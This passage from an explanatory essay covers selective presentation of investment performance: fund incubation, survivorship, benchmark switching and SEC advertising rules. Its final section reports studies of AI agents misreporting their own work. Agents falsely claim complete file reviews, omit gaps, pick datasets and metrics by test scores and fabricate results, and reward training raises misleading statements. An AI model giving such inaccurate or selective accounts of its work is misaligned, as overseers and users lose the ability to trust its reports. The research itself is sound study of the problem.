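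### Funds that no longer exist

Requiring a company to show all its funds would not completely solve the problem, because the company could close the bad ones first. If Northgate closed its two worst funds, the average return of the funds it shows would rise even though no investor had earned any more.

*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, 1997) found that leaving out closed funds raised the average fund's measured return by 0.43 percentage points a year in five-year samples and by about one point in samples longer than 15 years. The effect was larger in longer samples because most of the funds that disappeared had done badly for several years, and a longer sample leaves out more of those bad years. A rule requiring companies to publish the average return of all their funds would therefore have to include closed funds for as long as they existed.

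### Incubation

A company can also select funds before the public sees any of them. In a practice called incubation, it starts several small funds with its own money, runs them privately for a few years, then opens the successful ones to the public and closes the rest. Investors who see a newly opened fund with a three-year record don't know how many others the company started at the same time.

Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% a year after adjusting for risk, but lost this lead once they opened to the public. Incubated funds also attracted more money than other funds when they opened. According to the Darden School of Business, where Evans teaches, he studied about 1,000 US stock funds that started between 1996 and 2005, and companies had incubated almost a quarter of them.

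Besides luck, a tiny incubated fund can look good because the company gives it shares in "hot" initial public offerings (IPOs), whose price is likely to jump on the first day. A $20,000 gain on one of these raises the return of a $380,000 fund by more than five percentage points, but would add only about 0.02 points to the return of a $109 million fund.

The Van Kampen Growth Fund returned 61.99% in 1996, before it opened to the public, and never had more than $380,000 that year. More than half of the return came from shares in 31 hot IPOs, according to Financial Planning's *Fund Lawyers Mull Adequate Disclosure*. The SEC's *Van Kampen Investment Advisory Corp. and Alan Sachtleben* says that in January 1997, before the trustees were due to consider opening the fund, Van Kampen's chief investment officer received an article from the website *The Street* that questioned whether IPOs explained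 these "phenomenal" gains. The company opened the fund anyway and advertised the 61.99% without mentioning the effect of the IPOs. By then the fund had grown to $109 million, according to Financial Planning's *Van Kampen Fined for Performance Claims*.

Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that companies also opened many incubated funds that had done badly, often because funds of that type attract a lot of money. When companies do choose funds by performance, they seem to use the figure that looks best in an advertisement. In *Does Alpha Really Matter?* (2009), Evans found that funds with higher total returns were more likely to open, but risk-adjusted returns made no difference. A company looking for its most skilled managers would have considered risk-adjusted returns.

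### What regulators did about incubation

In September 1999 the SEC settled its first case of this kind, against Van Kampen. The company paid $100,000 and its former chief investment officer paid $25,000, without admitting or denying the findings. Dreyfus, another fund company, later agreed to pay $3 million to the SEC and the New York attorney general over similar allegations, some of them about inaccurate disclosure, according to Financial Planning's *Regulators Press Funds on Ad Disclosure*. In a speech about the two cases, an SEC official explained that a fund can calculate its returns exactly as Rule 482 requires and still mislead investors.

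Both cases concerned undisclosed IPO profits. Neither dealt with a company that incubates ten funds without any IPO shares and opens only the luckiest one to the public, which creates the same false impression. *Star Creation* (Palmiter and Taha, 2009) explains that SEC rules stop a fund from advertising returns from before it registered with the agency. But a company can register a fund, keep it out of public view while it builds a record, and then advertise that record without disclosing how many other funds the company closed. The paper argues for fuller disclosure or a ban.

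In 2010 Congress ordered a study of fund advertising that had to cover incubator funds. GAO's study described the concerns about incubation, but its only recommendation was about how regulators tell companies about new interpretations. Evans thinks that teaching investors works better than regulation. He also found that some managers moved their incubation to hedge funds and other private vehicles.

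Requiring a company to disclose how many funds it started alongside an incubated fund would cost very little. A company that started only one fund and did well would get credit for it, because companies that started ten would have to say so. Deciding which funds belong to the same group would be difficult, because a company could start them a few months apart or under different managers.

### Benchmarks

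Investors need a benchmark to judge a return, and a fund can choose the benchmark too. GAO estimated that 76% of the advertisements with performance information included a benchmark. Northgate Growth's 15.8% a year after fees looks poor next to a broad market return of 19%. If an index of medium-sized companies returned 14%, Northgate could present its 15.8% as a success.

Sensoy (2009), in *Performance Evaluation and Self-Designated Benchmark Indexes in the Mutual Fund Industry*, compared the benchmarks that US stock funds named in their prospectuses with the kinds of stocks they held, and found that many didn't match. For example, a fund that holds small companies might compare itself with the S&P 500, which consists of large ones. In years when small companies do better than large ones, the fund beats its benchmark even if its manager has no skill at picking stocks. Sensoy found that investors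 put more money into funds that beat their stated benchmarks, even mismatched ones. Some funds may have named the S&P 500 simply because it is well known, but the effect on investors is the same.

A fund can also replace its benchmark after seeing the results. Suppose Northgate Growth has returned 3.3% a year over five years:

| | Index return, per year | Northgate Growth compared with the index |
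|---|---|---|
| Old benchmark | 6.0% | 2.7 points behind |
| New benchmark | 2.0% | 1.3 points ahead |

The fund's return and holdings haven't changed, but it now appears to have beaten its benchmark for five years. In *Moving the Goalposts?*, Mullally and Rossi found that funds do change benchmarks to improve their past relative performance. The SEC requires a fund that changes the index in its performance table to explain why and to show the old index alongside the new one, but only for a year, after which readers see only the flattering comparison.

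In 2022 the SEC narrowed funds' choice of benchmark by redefining the "broad-based" index they must include in their prospectuses and annual reports. The index now has to represent the overall stock or bond market in which the fund invests, at home or abroad. A growth-stock fund can no longer meet the requirement with an index of growth stocks, although it may show one as well.

This makes it much harder for a fund to hide that it has done worse than the overall market, but it is less useful for judging the manager. A small-company fund can trail the overall market for years because small companies did badly, even if its manager picked good ones, so readers also need an index of small companies. The fund still chooses that second index and can replace it.

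### Related accounts

An investment adviser often manages dozens of accounts in the same way for different clients, and could advertise only the one that did best. The Marketing Rule restricts this through its requirements for related performance, which means the results of accounts whose policies, objectives and strategies are substantially similar to those of the service being advertised. An adviser that advertises these results must include all the related accounts, individually or combined. It may leave some out only if doing so doesn't make the results materially higher or change the time periods that the rule requires.

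Say an adviser has ten related accounts of equal size. Eight returned 9% and two returned 4%, for an average of 8%. The adviser can't drop the two weak accounts and advertise 9%. If those two had returned 14% instead, it could leave them out, because that would lower the advertised return.

The rule therefore limits which accounts an adviser can choose to show, while Rule 482 sets no such limit for mutual funds. But the limit applies only to accounts similar to the advertised service, so an adviser with ten different strategies can still advertise the one that happened to perform best, subject to the general ban on misleading advertisements.

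### Hypothetical performance

Selection is hardest to detect in back-tests, where an adviser calculates what a strategy would have earned on past prices, with no client's money invested. Running 100 real funds takes years and costs money, but a computer can try 100 strategies on the same ten years of data in seconds. The best of them will look good because it was picked from so many, as would the best of 100 funds.

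Fortune (2014) describes how F-Squared, an asset manager, promoted a strategy that it said had returned 200% between mid-2001 and September 2008, about twice as much as the market. F-Squared did not license the strategy until 2008. By June 2014 the firm managed $27.7 billion.

Around 2010, staff at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, decided that back-tested returns in mutual fund advertisements were misleading because investors might mistake them for actual returns. FINRA announced this only in letters to companies that submitted new advertisements. As GAO pointed out, a company with an older, approved advertisement could keep using it without knowing that the interpretation had changed.

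The Marketing Rule takes a different approach for advisers. It allows hypothetical performance, which includes model, back-tested, targeted and projected returns, on three conditions. The adviser must

- adopt and follow policies meant to ensure that the figure is relevant to the likely finances and goals of the intended audience
- give that audience enough information to understand the criteria and assumptions behind the figure
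- give it enough information to understand the risks and limits of relying on the figure, or, for investors in private funds, offer to provide this.

An adviser that meets these conditions doesn't have to use the one-, five- and ten-year periods. The SEC thought advisers generally couldn't meet the first condition in advertisements to the general public, whose finances they don't know. The rule thus depends more on who sees the figure than on how the adviser arrived at it. It doesn't expressly require an adviser to disclose how many strategies it tried, although a reader arguably needs to know this to understand a back-test.

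### The Titan case

Titan Global Capital Management, an investment adviser that sold its services through an app, advertised an annualized return of up to 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy. It had taken the strategy's result for its first three weeks and assumed that the same growth would continue all year. A three-week return of about 21% is enough to produce the figure:

> 1.21^(365/21) ≈ 28

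At that rate, $1,000 becomes about $28,000, a gain of 2,700%. Annualizing compounds the three-week return about 17 times, so small differences in it become very large. If the strategy had returned 10% in those three weeks, the annualized figure would have been about 420%.

The SEC brought its first case under the Marketing Rule in August 2023, against Titan, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. The 2,700% return Titan advertised was hypothetical because no account had earned it. Titan hadn't adopted the policies the rule requires for hypothetical returns, and its advertisement left out important assumptions, including that three weeks of growth would continue.

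Titan annualized its return with a standard method that advisers use legitimately for periods longer than a year. The voluntary Global Investment Performance Standards ban annualizing returns for shorter periods. Such a ban would have stopped Titan's claim without anyone having to consider the audience or the disclosures.

### Composites

The same standards address selection among accounts by requiring firms to group all accounts with a similar mandate, objective or strategy into a composite. Every fee-paying account for which the firm makes the investment decisions must belong to at least one composite, so a firm can't leave out an account because it did badly. If a client leaves, the account's past results stay in the composite's record, which prevents the distortion that Carhart measured.

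The firm still defines the composites. Suppose it has 20 growth-stock accounts of equal size, of which 12 returned 6% and eight, which held more technology stocks, returned 11%. A single composite would show 8%. If the firm had set up a separate composite for technology-oriented growth accounts, it could advertise the 11% return. Prospective clients would have to ask for its list of composites to find the other one.

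Firms also have some choice over which accounts a composite includes. They decide how large an account must be to join, how soon a new account enters, and when a client's restrictions are so tight that the firm no longer really controls the investments. Accounts excluded under these policies don't count toward the composite's return. The standards require firms to write the policies down and apply them consistently.

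They also forbid firms to change a composite's definition retroactively. The firm with 20 growth accounts would have to define the group before it knew which accounts would do best, so it couldn't redraw the group around technology stocks after they had done well. A mutual fund that changes its benchmark faces no such restriction, and can compare its past returns with an index it chose afterwards.

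## Warnings, and the general ban on misleading presentation

No specific rule stops Northgate from advertising only the best of its four funds, but the advertisement must still include a warning about past returns and must not mislead. Regulation G also bans misleading presentation, but it doesn't require companies to print a warning next to their adjusted earnings.

### What the SEC's warning covers

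Under Rule 482, a fund that advertises its returns must warn that past performance does not guarantee future results and that investors may get back less than they paid. It must also say that current performance may be lower or higher than the returns quoted, but it can choose how to word these warnings.

Taha (2019), in *Exploiting Pre-Existing Beliefs*, considers this warning too weak. An investor who thinks that funds with high returns will probably keep earning them can accept the warning and still think so. Saying that high returns are not guaranteed to continue may even suggest that they are likely to. Taha also draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people interpret a remark by assuming it is relevant. Readers who see that a fund has paid to print its returns will assume that the returns matter to their decision, even if they had no view on this beforehand.

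### Tests of the warning

Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings*, tested the SEC's warning against no warning and against a stronger one. Their subjects were more than 500 business, law and undergraduate students at two universities, according to Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading*. Each student saw one version of an advertisement for an invented stock fund, adapted from a real advertisement in *Money* magazine. The versions differed in how strong and how prominent the warning was. The students then said how likely they were to invest and what return they expected.

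Students who saw the SEC's warning were as likely to invest as students who saw no warning, and they expected the same returns. A stronger version began, "Do not expect the fund's quoted past performance to continue in the future." It also said that funds that have beaten their peers generally don't keep doing so, and that strong performance is often a matter of chance. This version worked much better, though some students still relied on the past returns.

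The students were stating intentions and had no money at stake. As the researchers conceded, the students also probably read the advertisement more closely than someone leafing through a magazine would, so the experiment likely overstates the effect of any warning. The SEC's warning failed even with these attentive readers, so it is unlikely to work on inattentive ones. The stronger warning succeeded in the experiment but may be less effective outside it.

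Later experiments agree about the SEC's warning. In Newall and Parker, in *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture*, 1,003 Americans recruited online chose one of four funds with similar strategies. The most expensive charged 2% a year and had returned 8%, while the cheapest charged 0.5% and had returned 2%. Each participant saw one of four warnings:

| Warning | Chose the fund with the highest past return | Chose the cheapest fund |
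|---|---|---|
| Past performance does not guarantee future results | 43.1% | 12.3% |
| Fees are a permanent loss, whatever the investment does | 38.0% | 14.7% |
| Fees are the most important factor in performance | 32.7% | 17.9% |
| Some people go by past performance, but low-fee funds have the best future results | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The second warning's results did not differ significantly from the first's, but those of the other two did. Participants earned a bonus between 4 and 10 cents depending on the fund they chose, so they had little reason to think hard. Even so, nearly four in five of those who read the most effective warning did not pick the cheapest fund, although that warning came close to giving them the answer.

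Newall and Parker also tried stating each fund's fee as its cost in dollars over ten years. On $1,000, a 1% annual fee costs about $149 if the fund returns 4% a year after fees, and $208 if it returns 8%. Participants focused more on fees in this form, even when past returns were higher. This may be more useful than any warning, because it gives readers a number to compare with the advertised return.

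Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021), in *Fooled by Success*, ran seven experiments on why the SEC's warning fails. They found that people understood it but misapplied it because they believed a run of good returns would continue. A stronger warning helped only if it directly addressed that belief. Experience doesn't seem to correct the error either. *Persistence is futile* (Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton, 2021) reports experiments in which 1,600 people chose funds 60 times in a row, seeing the results as they went. They kept chasing past performance, and the standard warning did not help most of them.

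Other compulsory disclaimers have also performed poorly. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, reviewed 18 experiments. The disclaimers increased confusion in all of them, and were useless or harmful in the 15 that measured perceptions, attitudes or decisions. Green and Armstrong also ran their own experiment, in which shoppers in Florida recommended one of two dentists for implant surgery. The share who recommended the less-qualified dentist was 13% when the better-qualified dentist's advertisement had no disclaimer and 21% when it included one required by the state.

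With only about 100 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The researchers ran the experiment for a lawsuit over the disclaimer, and they oppose such requirements in principle. They also cite an analysis in which product safety warnings increased compliance by an average of 15.7%, so warnings can work when they tell people something useful they didn't know.

### A stronger warning, or no advertised returns

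Palmiter and Taha (2012), in *Mutual Fund Performance Advertising*, argue that the SEC should at least require a stronger warning and should consider bringing back its former ban on advertising performance. In comments to *Financial Advisor*, Taha asked why the SEC should permit performance data at all if a good disclosure gets people to disregard the data. The Investment Company Institute, which represents the fund industry, replied that mutual funds were already the most regulated and transparent products available.

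Taha compares this with the regulation of additive-free cigarettes, which many smokers wrongly thought were safer. Around 2000, the Federal Trade Commission let three tobacco companies keep advertising that their cigarettes had no additives if they also stated that this did not make the cigarettes safer. Many smokers still believed that it did. A 2009 law requires companies to get permission from the Food and Drug Administration to market tobacco as free of a substance. In 2015 the agency sent warning letters to the makers of Natural American Spirit and Winston cigarettes over their "additive free" labels.

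The comparison is imperfect, because a fund's past returns have some legitimate uses. They show how much the fund's value has varied, and when two funds track the same index, the difference between their returns mostly reflects their fees. A ban would remove this information. The SEC's present wording is hard to defend, because a better warning would cost funds almost nothing. Replacing it would be the sensible first step.

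### The general bans

Rule 100(b) of Regulation G bans both false statements and misleading omissions. The SEC judges a non-GAAP measure in light of the circumstances and whatever the company published alongside it, so the same adjusted profit can be acceptable in one press release and misleading in another.

A company can break Regulation G without committing fraud. Rule 10b-5, the main antifraud rule for securities, requires the SEC or a shareholder to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, but the SEC can enforce Rule 100(b) without showing that. Complying with Regulation G also does not automatically protect a company from a fraud claim. The SEC wrote in 2003 that it could bring charges under both Regulation G and Rule 10b-5 over the same disclosure if the facts justified it.

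The Marketing Rule contains a longer set of general prohibitions. In an advertisement, an investment adviser may not

- make an untrue statement of a material fact, or omit a material fact needed to keep a statement from misleading
- state a material fact without a reasonable basis for believing it can substantiate the statement if the SEC asks
- include information reasonably likely to lead readers to an untrue or misleading conclusion about a material fact
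- discuss benefits without "fair and balanced" treatment of any material risks or limitations
- refer to specific investment advice in a way that is not fair and balanced
- include or leave out performance results, or choose time periods, in a way that is not fair and balanced
- mislead readers materially in any other way.

The requirement to substantiate claims makes enforcement much easier. If Northgate claims to have the lowest staff turnover in its industry, the SEC can ask Northgate for the evidence and doesn't have to find out for itself whether the claim is true.

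"Fair and balanced" has no fixed definition. Suppose Northgate's private fund has made 20 investments and its brochure describes three that at least doubled in value. Northgate could defend the brochure much more easily if it described the three largest investments instead and explained that it chose them by size. If it kept the three winners and added that "not all investments performed as well," the brochure would be harder to judge, because readers still wouldn't know whether the other 17 did slightly worse or lost everything.

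### Half-truths and silence

Almost any statement leaves something out, so a ban on misleading omissions needs a limit. The U.S. Supreme Court set one in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) for lawsuits under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. A Macquarie subsidiary stored bulk liquids, including a high-sulfur fuel oil. IMO 2020, an international regulation, was about to restrict sulfur in shipping fuel, which threatened demand for the oil. Moab, a shareholder, argued that Macquarie should have discussed the threat in its reports, because the SEC requires companies to disclose known trends that could affect their results.

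The Court unanimously distinguished half-truths from pure omissions. A half-truth states the truth "only so far as it goes" and leaves out critical qualifying information. A pure omission is silence in circumstances that give it no special meaning. In Justice Sonia Sotomayor's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, and makes a pure omission if he doesn't mention the cake. Shareholders can sue over half-truths under this part of the rule, but not over pure omissions. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts.

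Suppose Larkfield's largest customer cancels its orders. If Larkfield says nothing about its orders, that is a pure omission. If it announces that "orders from new customers rose 30%", it has probably told a half-truth, because investors would take that as good news about orders in general. Trump Hotels told a half-truth when it announced earnings before a one-time charge without mentioning the one-time gain.

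The SEC can still punish a company for failing to disclose something its rules require, even if the omission made no statement misleading. By the same reasoning, the SEC can bring a case over a missing reconciliation alone, but shareholders suing under this part of Rule 10b-5 would have to show that the omission made something the company said a half-truth.

Rule 100(b) itself covers only half-truths, because it applies only when a company publishes a non-GAAP measure. A company does not break the rule if it stops publishing adjusted earnings in a quarter when they would look bad.

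### When disclosure is not enough

The SEC staff say in Question 100.06 that even detailed disclosure cannot keep some non-GAAP measures from misleading investors, though they give no example. This limits the usual defense of companies accused of telling half-truths, which is that they disclosed everything a reader needed.

Suppose Larkfield makes eight lines of instruments. With all its costs and gains allocated among the lines, five made a combined $9.0 million last quarter and three lost a combined $24.0 million, for a GAAP operating loss of $15.0 million. Larkfield announces the loss first, then reports a "proven-line profit" of $9.0 million, with a page that names the three excluded lines and gives the loss on each.

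This figure can never be negative, because any line that loses money drops out of it. If a line that earned $3.0 million this quarter loses $6.0 million in the next and nothing else changes, the results will be:

| | This quarter | Next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| GAAP operating result | −$15.0 million | −$24.0 million |
| "Proven-line profit" | $9.0 million | $6.0 million |

Disclosing the excluded losses doesn't fix Larkfield's measure, which would show a profit however badly the company did. Larkfield could argue that nobody is misled, because any reader can add the losses back. Rule 100(b) gives this argument some support, since the SEC must judge the measure together with the information that accompanies it. But the experiments on fund warnings suggest that many readers who understand a qualification won't apply it. Professional analysts probably would, so the staff's position makes most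 sense as protection for other readers.

Suppose instead that Larkfield had announced a year earlier that it would close the three lines, and had reported the other five separately ever since. The $9.0 million would then be a reasonable guide to the remaining business, and it would include the loss if one of those five started losing money. The number and the disclosures are the same as before, but Larkfield chose the lines before it knew the results.

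The harder case is a company that decides on the closures in the last week of the quarter, when it has a good idea of the results. It may have a sound business reason and also like how the new figure looks. It can't tell from Question 100.06 whether it can publish the figure, because the staff define how bad a measure has to be by its effect on investors, which a company can't observe before publication. It could ask the staff beforehand, but few companies could wait for an answer with an earnings release due. A cautious company would drop the figure, and investors might lose useful information.

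### Who enforces the fund rules

FINRA reviews mutual fund advertisements that fund distributors submit to it. The SEC's examiners inspect investment advisers, including their marketing, and publish risk alerts about the faults they often find. Their December 2025 alert covered testimonials, endorsements and ratings by outside firms. One common fault was failing to disclose clearly that the adviser had paid for a recommendation.

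The SEC also brings cases. After Titan, it announced three groups of settlements under the Marketing Rule:

| Announced | Advisers | Combined penalties | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 9 | $850,000 | Hypothetical returns on public websites without the required policies |
| April 2024 | 5 | $200,000 | The same |
| September 2024 | 9 | $1,240,000 | Untrue or unsubstantiated claims, and testimonials, endorsements or ratings without the required disclosures |

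One adviser, GeaSphere, paid half of the April 2024 total. The SEC found that GeaSphere had also advertised misleading model returns and could not substantiate some of its performance claims. The other four paid less because they had corrected their advertisements before the SEC contacted them.

The 23 advisers paid an average of about $100,000 each, an amount that would matter only to a small firm. Most of the cases concerned a missing policy, disclosure or piece of evidence. The SEC could establish these faults by looking at a website and asking for documents, without showing what readers had concluded from the advertisement.

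### Specific rules and general standards

The case for specific rules is that companies can only obey requirements they can identify before they publish, which is possible with specific rules but often not with general standards. The case for a general standard is that presenters can find more ways to mislead than a regulator can list, so specific rules leave some misleading figures lawful.

Specific rules give companies more certainty than general standards do, but the advantage is smaller than it looks. Larkfield can easily tell whether its headline puts the GAAP loss first, but it can't be sure whether a restructuring charge is "reasonably likely" to recur within two years, which is also a test in a specific rule. General standards also become more certain as regulators explain them. Questions 100.01 to 100.05 all apply Rule 100(b), and a company that reads them learns much more about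 the ban than it would from the rule's text alone.

Compliance with specific rules is easier to check than compliance with the general ban. Anyone could see what was wrong with ADT's headlines, whereas the SEC needed internal documents to show that DXC had misclassified its costs. But a regulator risks spending too much time on the violations that are easiest to see, as the SEC staff may have done in their many letters about non-GAAP income statements.

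The evidence suggests that standards are harder to evade than specific rules. Larkfield can escape the two-year test by deleting the word "non-recurring", and Northgate can meet Rule 482's requirements for returns while advertising only its luckiest fund. Neither tactic would be safe under a standard that depends on what readers are likely to believe. But a standard is only harder to evade if someone notices the problem. Analysts discovered the gain from the café by asking where the revenue had come from, and no wording of the ban would have revealed it sooner.

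The most serious objection to standards is that they may not give fair notice, so a company can pay a penalty for something no one had told it was wrong. The objection is weak when the company knew it was misleading people, as Newell did when it called disappointing sales "strong", and much stronger when the company published an unusual measure in good faith and explained it fully. In the second case, the SEC can send a comment letter first and seek a penalty only if the company persists, as the SEC did with MDC Partners over prominence. The first misleading figure would then go unpunished, but the company would know what it had to change.

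## How AI systems report on their own work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, editing code and running tests, and then summarizes what it did. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) compares the user and agent to a superior and a subordinate, because the user gives a broad instruction, waits for the outcome and doesn't see the work in between. The agent therefore has much of the discretion that a company has over how to present its results in an earnings release. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reader may also be another agent that resumes the work later, or an automated evaluator that scores it.

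Any summary has to leave out most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 355,942 recorded actions from 5,851 real sessions in which developers used coding agents. The agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and someone who read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

Suppose a company asks an agent to check 50 files for security problems, and the agent opens 30. If it reports that it reviewed all 50 and found two problems, the report is false, and the company could prove that from the log of the agent's actions. If it reports only that it found two problems, the report is true, but a reader will probably conclude that the 20 unopened files are safe.

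A developer's report on its model differs from an agent's report on its own work because people choose what goes into it. When Meta or Anthropic publishes a test score, its employees have decided which tests to run and which results to release. Most of the evidence below concerns agents, and the last part concerns developers.

### AI research systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that design and run machine-learning experiments and write papers on the results. The researchers invented a task, classifying strings of colored shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have encountered it before.

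The researchers first offered each system 20 datasets of varying difficulty and asked it to choose four. The datasets had random names and were listed in random order, but each came with the best score that earlier methods had supposedly achieved, which was higher for the easier datasets. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty, taking the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty tiers, compared with 18.0% when the researchers removed the scores. A reader of the resulting paper would see good results on four datasets and have no reason to suspect that the other 16 were mostly harder.

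The systems also had two equally valid measures of accuracy to choose from, and the researchers corrupted the test data so that one would be lower. Neither system consistently picked the higher one. When the instructions listed the shape-weighted measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was lower. The AI Scientist v2 used neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and substituted others, such as one it devised itself.

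In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly should then score only about 80% or 70%, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs, without having trained on the test data. In these and two other runs, it had used a small sample of the data or made up a new dataset, and it sometimes left this out of its papers. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and did not disclose it either time. A score of 100% on an easier dataset can be calculated correctly, as Northgate's 17.5% was.

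The clearest evidence of selection came from the step in which each system picks the experiment to pursue or report. Researchers normally develop a method on training data, compare versions on validation data, and use the test data once, at the end. If they try many versions on the test data and report the best, the score will be too high for the same reason that the luckiest of 30 funds has a high return. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments, ranked the same way on all three kinds of data. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else alone:

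| | Chose the experiment with the best training and validation scores | Chose the one with the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original scores | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original scores | 82.0% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

Each row covers 200 trials. The reversal created experiments that would rarely occur naturally, so these percentages don't measure how much selection inflates the results of an ordinary paper. Both systems are also old by the standards of late 2026. But the experiment shows that test scores influenced what the systems selected, and readers may not be able to tell this from the finished paper. When Luo and colleagues had an AI model look for these faults using the paper alone, its accuracy was 51.4%, about chance. Adding the logs and code raised its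 accuracy to 74.0%, though it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

Some research agents report false results. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a 2025 study in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the cases inspected.

### Training on human approval

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead. In one example, which resembles the Northgate case, an AI assistant tells a customer that a fund "has demonstrated strong returns" but leaves out its high risks.

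They wanted to know how paltering changes with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that makes a model more likely to give answers people rate highly. They tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. In the main test, the model helped a shopper choose a product. It had information about the product's features, but the shopper could see only the price.

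After the training, more than 80% of answers got the top satisfaction rating. Paltering rose by 57.8% and claims without evidence by 55.6%. Outright falsehoods also became more common. When Llama-3-8b was given information showing that a product lacked the feature the shopper wanted, it claimed the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards. The researchers also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. They concluded that it had become less likely to report the truth, not more confused about it.

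Paltering also did more damage after the training. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of statement reduced the value shoppers got from their decisions, holding the other kinds constant. The loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unverified claims barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.53.

In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, paltering rose by only 7.9%, so the shopping result may be extreme. An AI model did the labeling, and people who labeled the same kind of text agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. The assistants were describing products, not their own work. The study makes it plausible that rewarding satisfied readers produces misleading reports, but it doesn't measure how often agents write them.

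### Coding agents' summaries

Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%). They also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and found that 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Most of the rest misdescribed a result, credited it to the wrong version or place, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

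Many of these claims rested on true facts. One agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy", based on a status check that had come back healthy for the previous version. A reader who checked only the test results or the service's status would have found nothing wrong.

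Yang and colleagues counted what agents claimed, so their 37.2% doesn't include reports that misled only by omission. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured both claims and omissions. The researchers gave 12 models five tasks that required reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. Every set was small enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

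By that lenient standard, agents still left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. An AI judge then sorted the reports on those runs:

| | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
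| All 12 models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Smyth and colleagues classify reviews in the last two columns as "misleading", which covers 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. Grok-4.6 made false claims in 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of the 12 models, but left the gap unmentioned in another 65.9%. Opus 5 made false claims in 59.0% but never left the gap unmentioned, so its total rate of misleading reports was also 59.0%, the lowest of the 12. A test that counted only false claims would rank Grok-4.6 first and Opus 5 eighth.

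The researchers had planted defects in the files to see what someone relying on the agents' reports could miss. Agents that read every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Those that left files unread without saying so missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted they hadn't read everything missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers would know to look further.

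Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made Anthropic's models look worse.

Checking an agent's report against its log can catch many false claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's recorded actions. It found 87.0% of the false or unsupported claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. The same underlying model found only 59.7% when asked whether it could see any unfaithful claims. But the detector starts from the claims in the report, so it isn't designed to notice a file that the agent neither read nor mentioned.

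### Developers' measurements of honesty

Developers publish some figures of their own in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 as reporting that the model's summaries of its coding work were dishonest 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. Both results can be right because they come from different tasks, but the 4.6% is not a general rate of dishonesty.

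In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reported that the model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task. The company also found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low.

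Both findings are mainly about false statements. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for an earlier model, Anthropic defines honesty more broadly, also ruling out false impressions created through framing, omission or technically true statements. A separate rate for misleading but true summaries would be more useful to a reader than another figure for false ones.

Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviors it found in coding work by its GPT-5.6 models. They also cite METR, which evaluates AI models and has documented agents inventing accomplishments or presenting them misleadingly.

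### Strategy, training or error

Researchers can't assume that an AI agent misleads on purpose, as a company presumably does when it moves its GAAP loss to page nine. The studies point to different causes.

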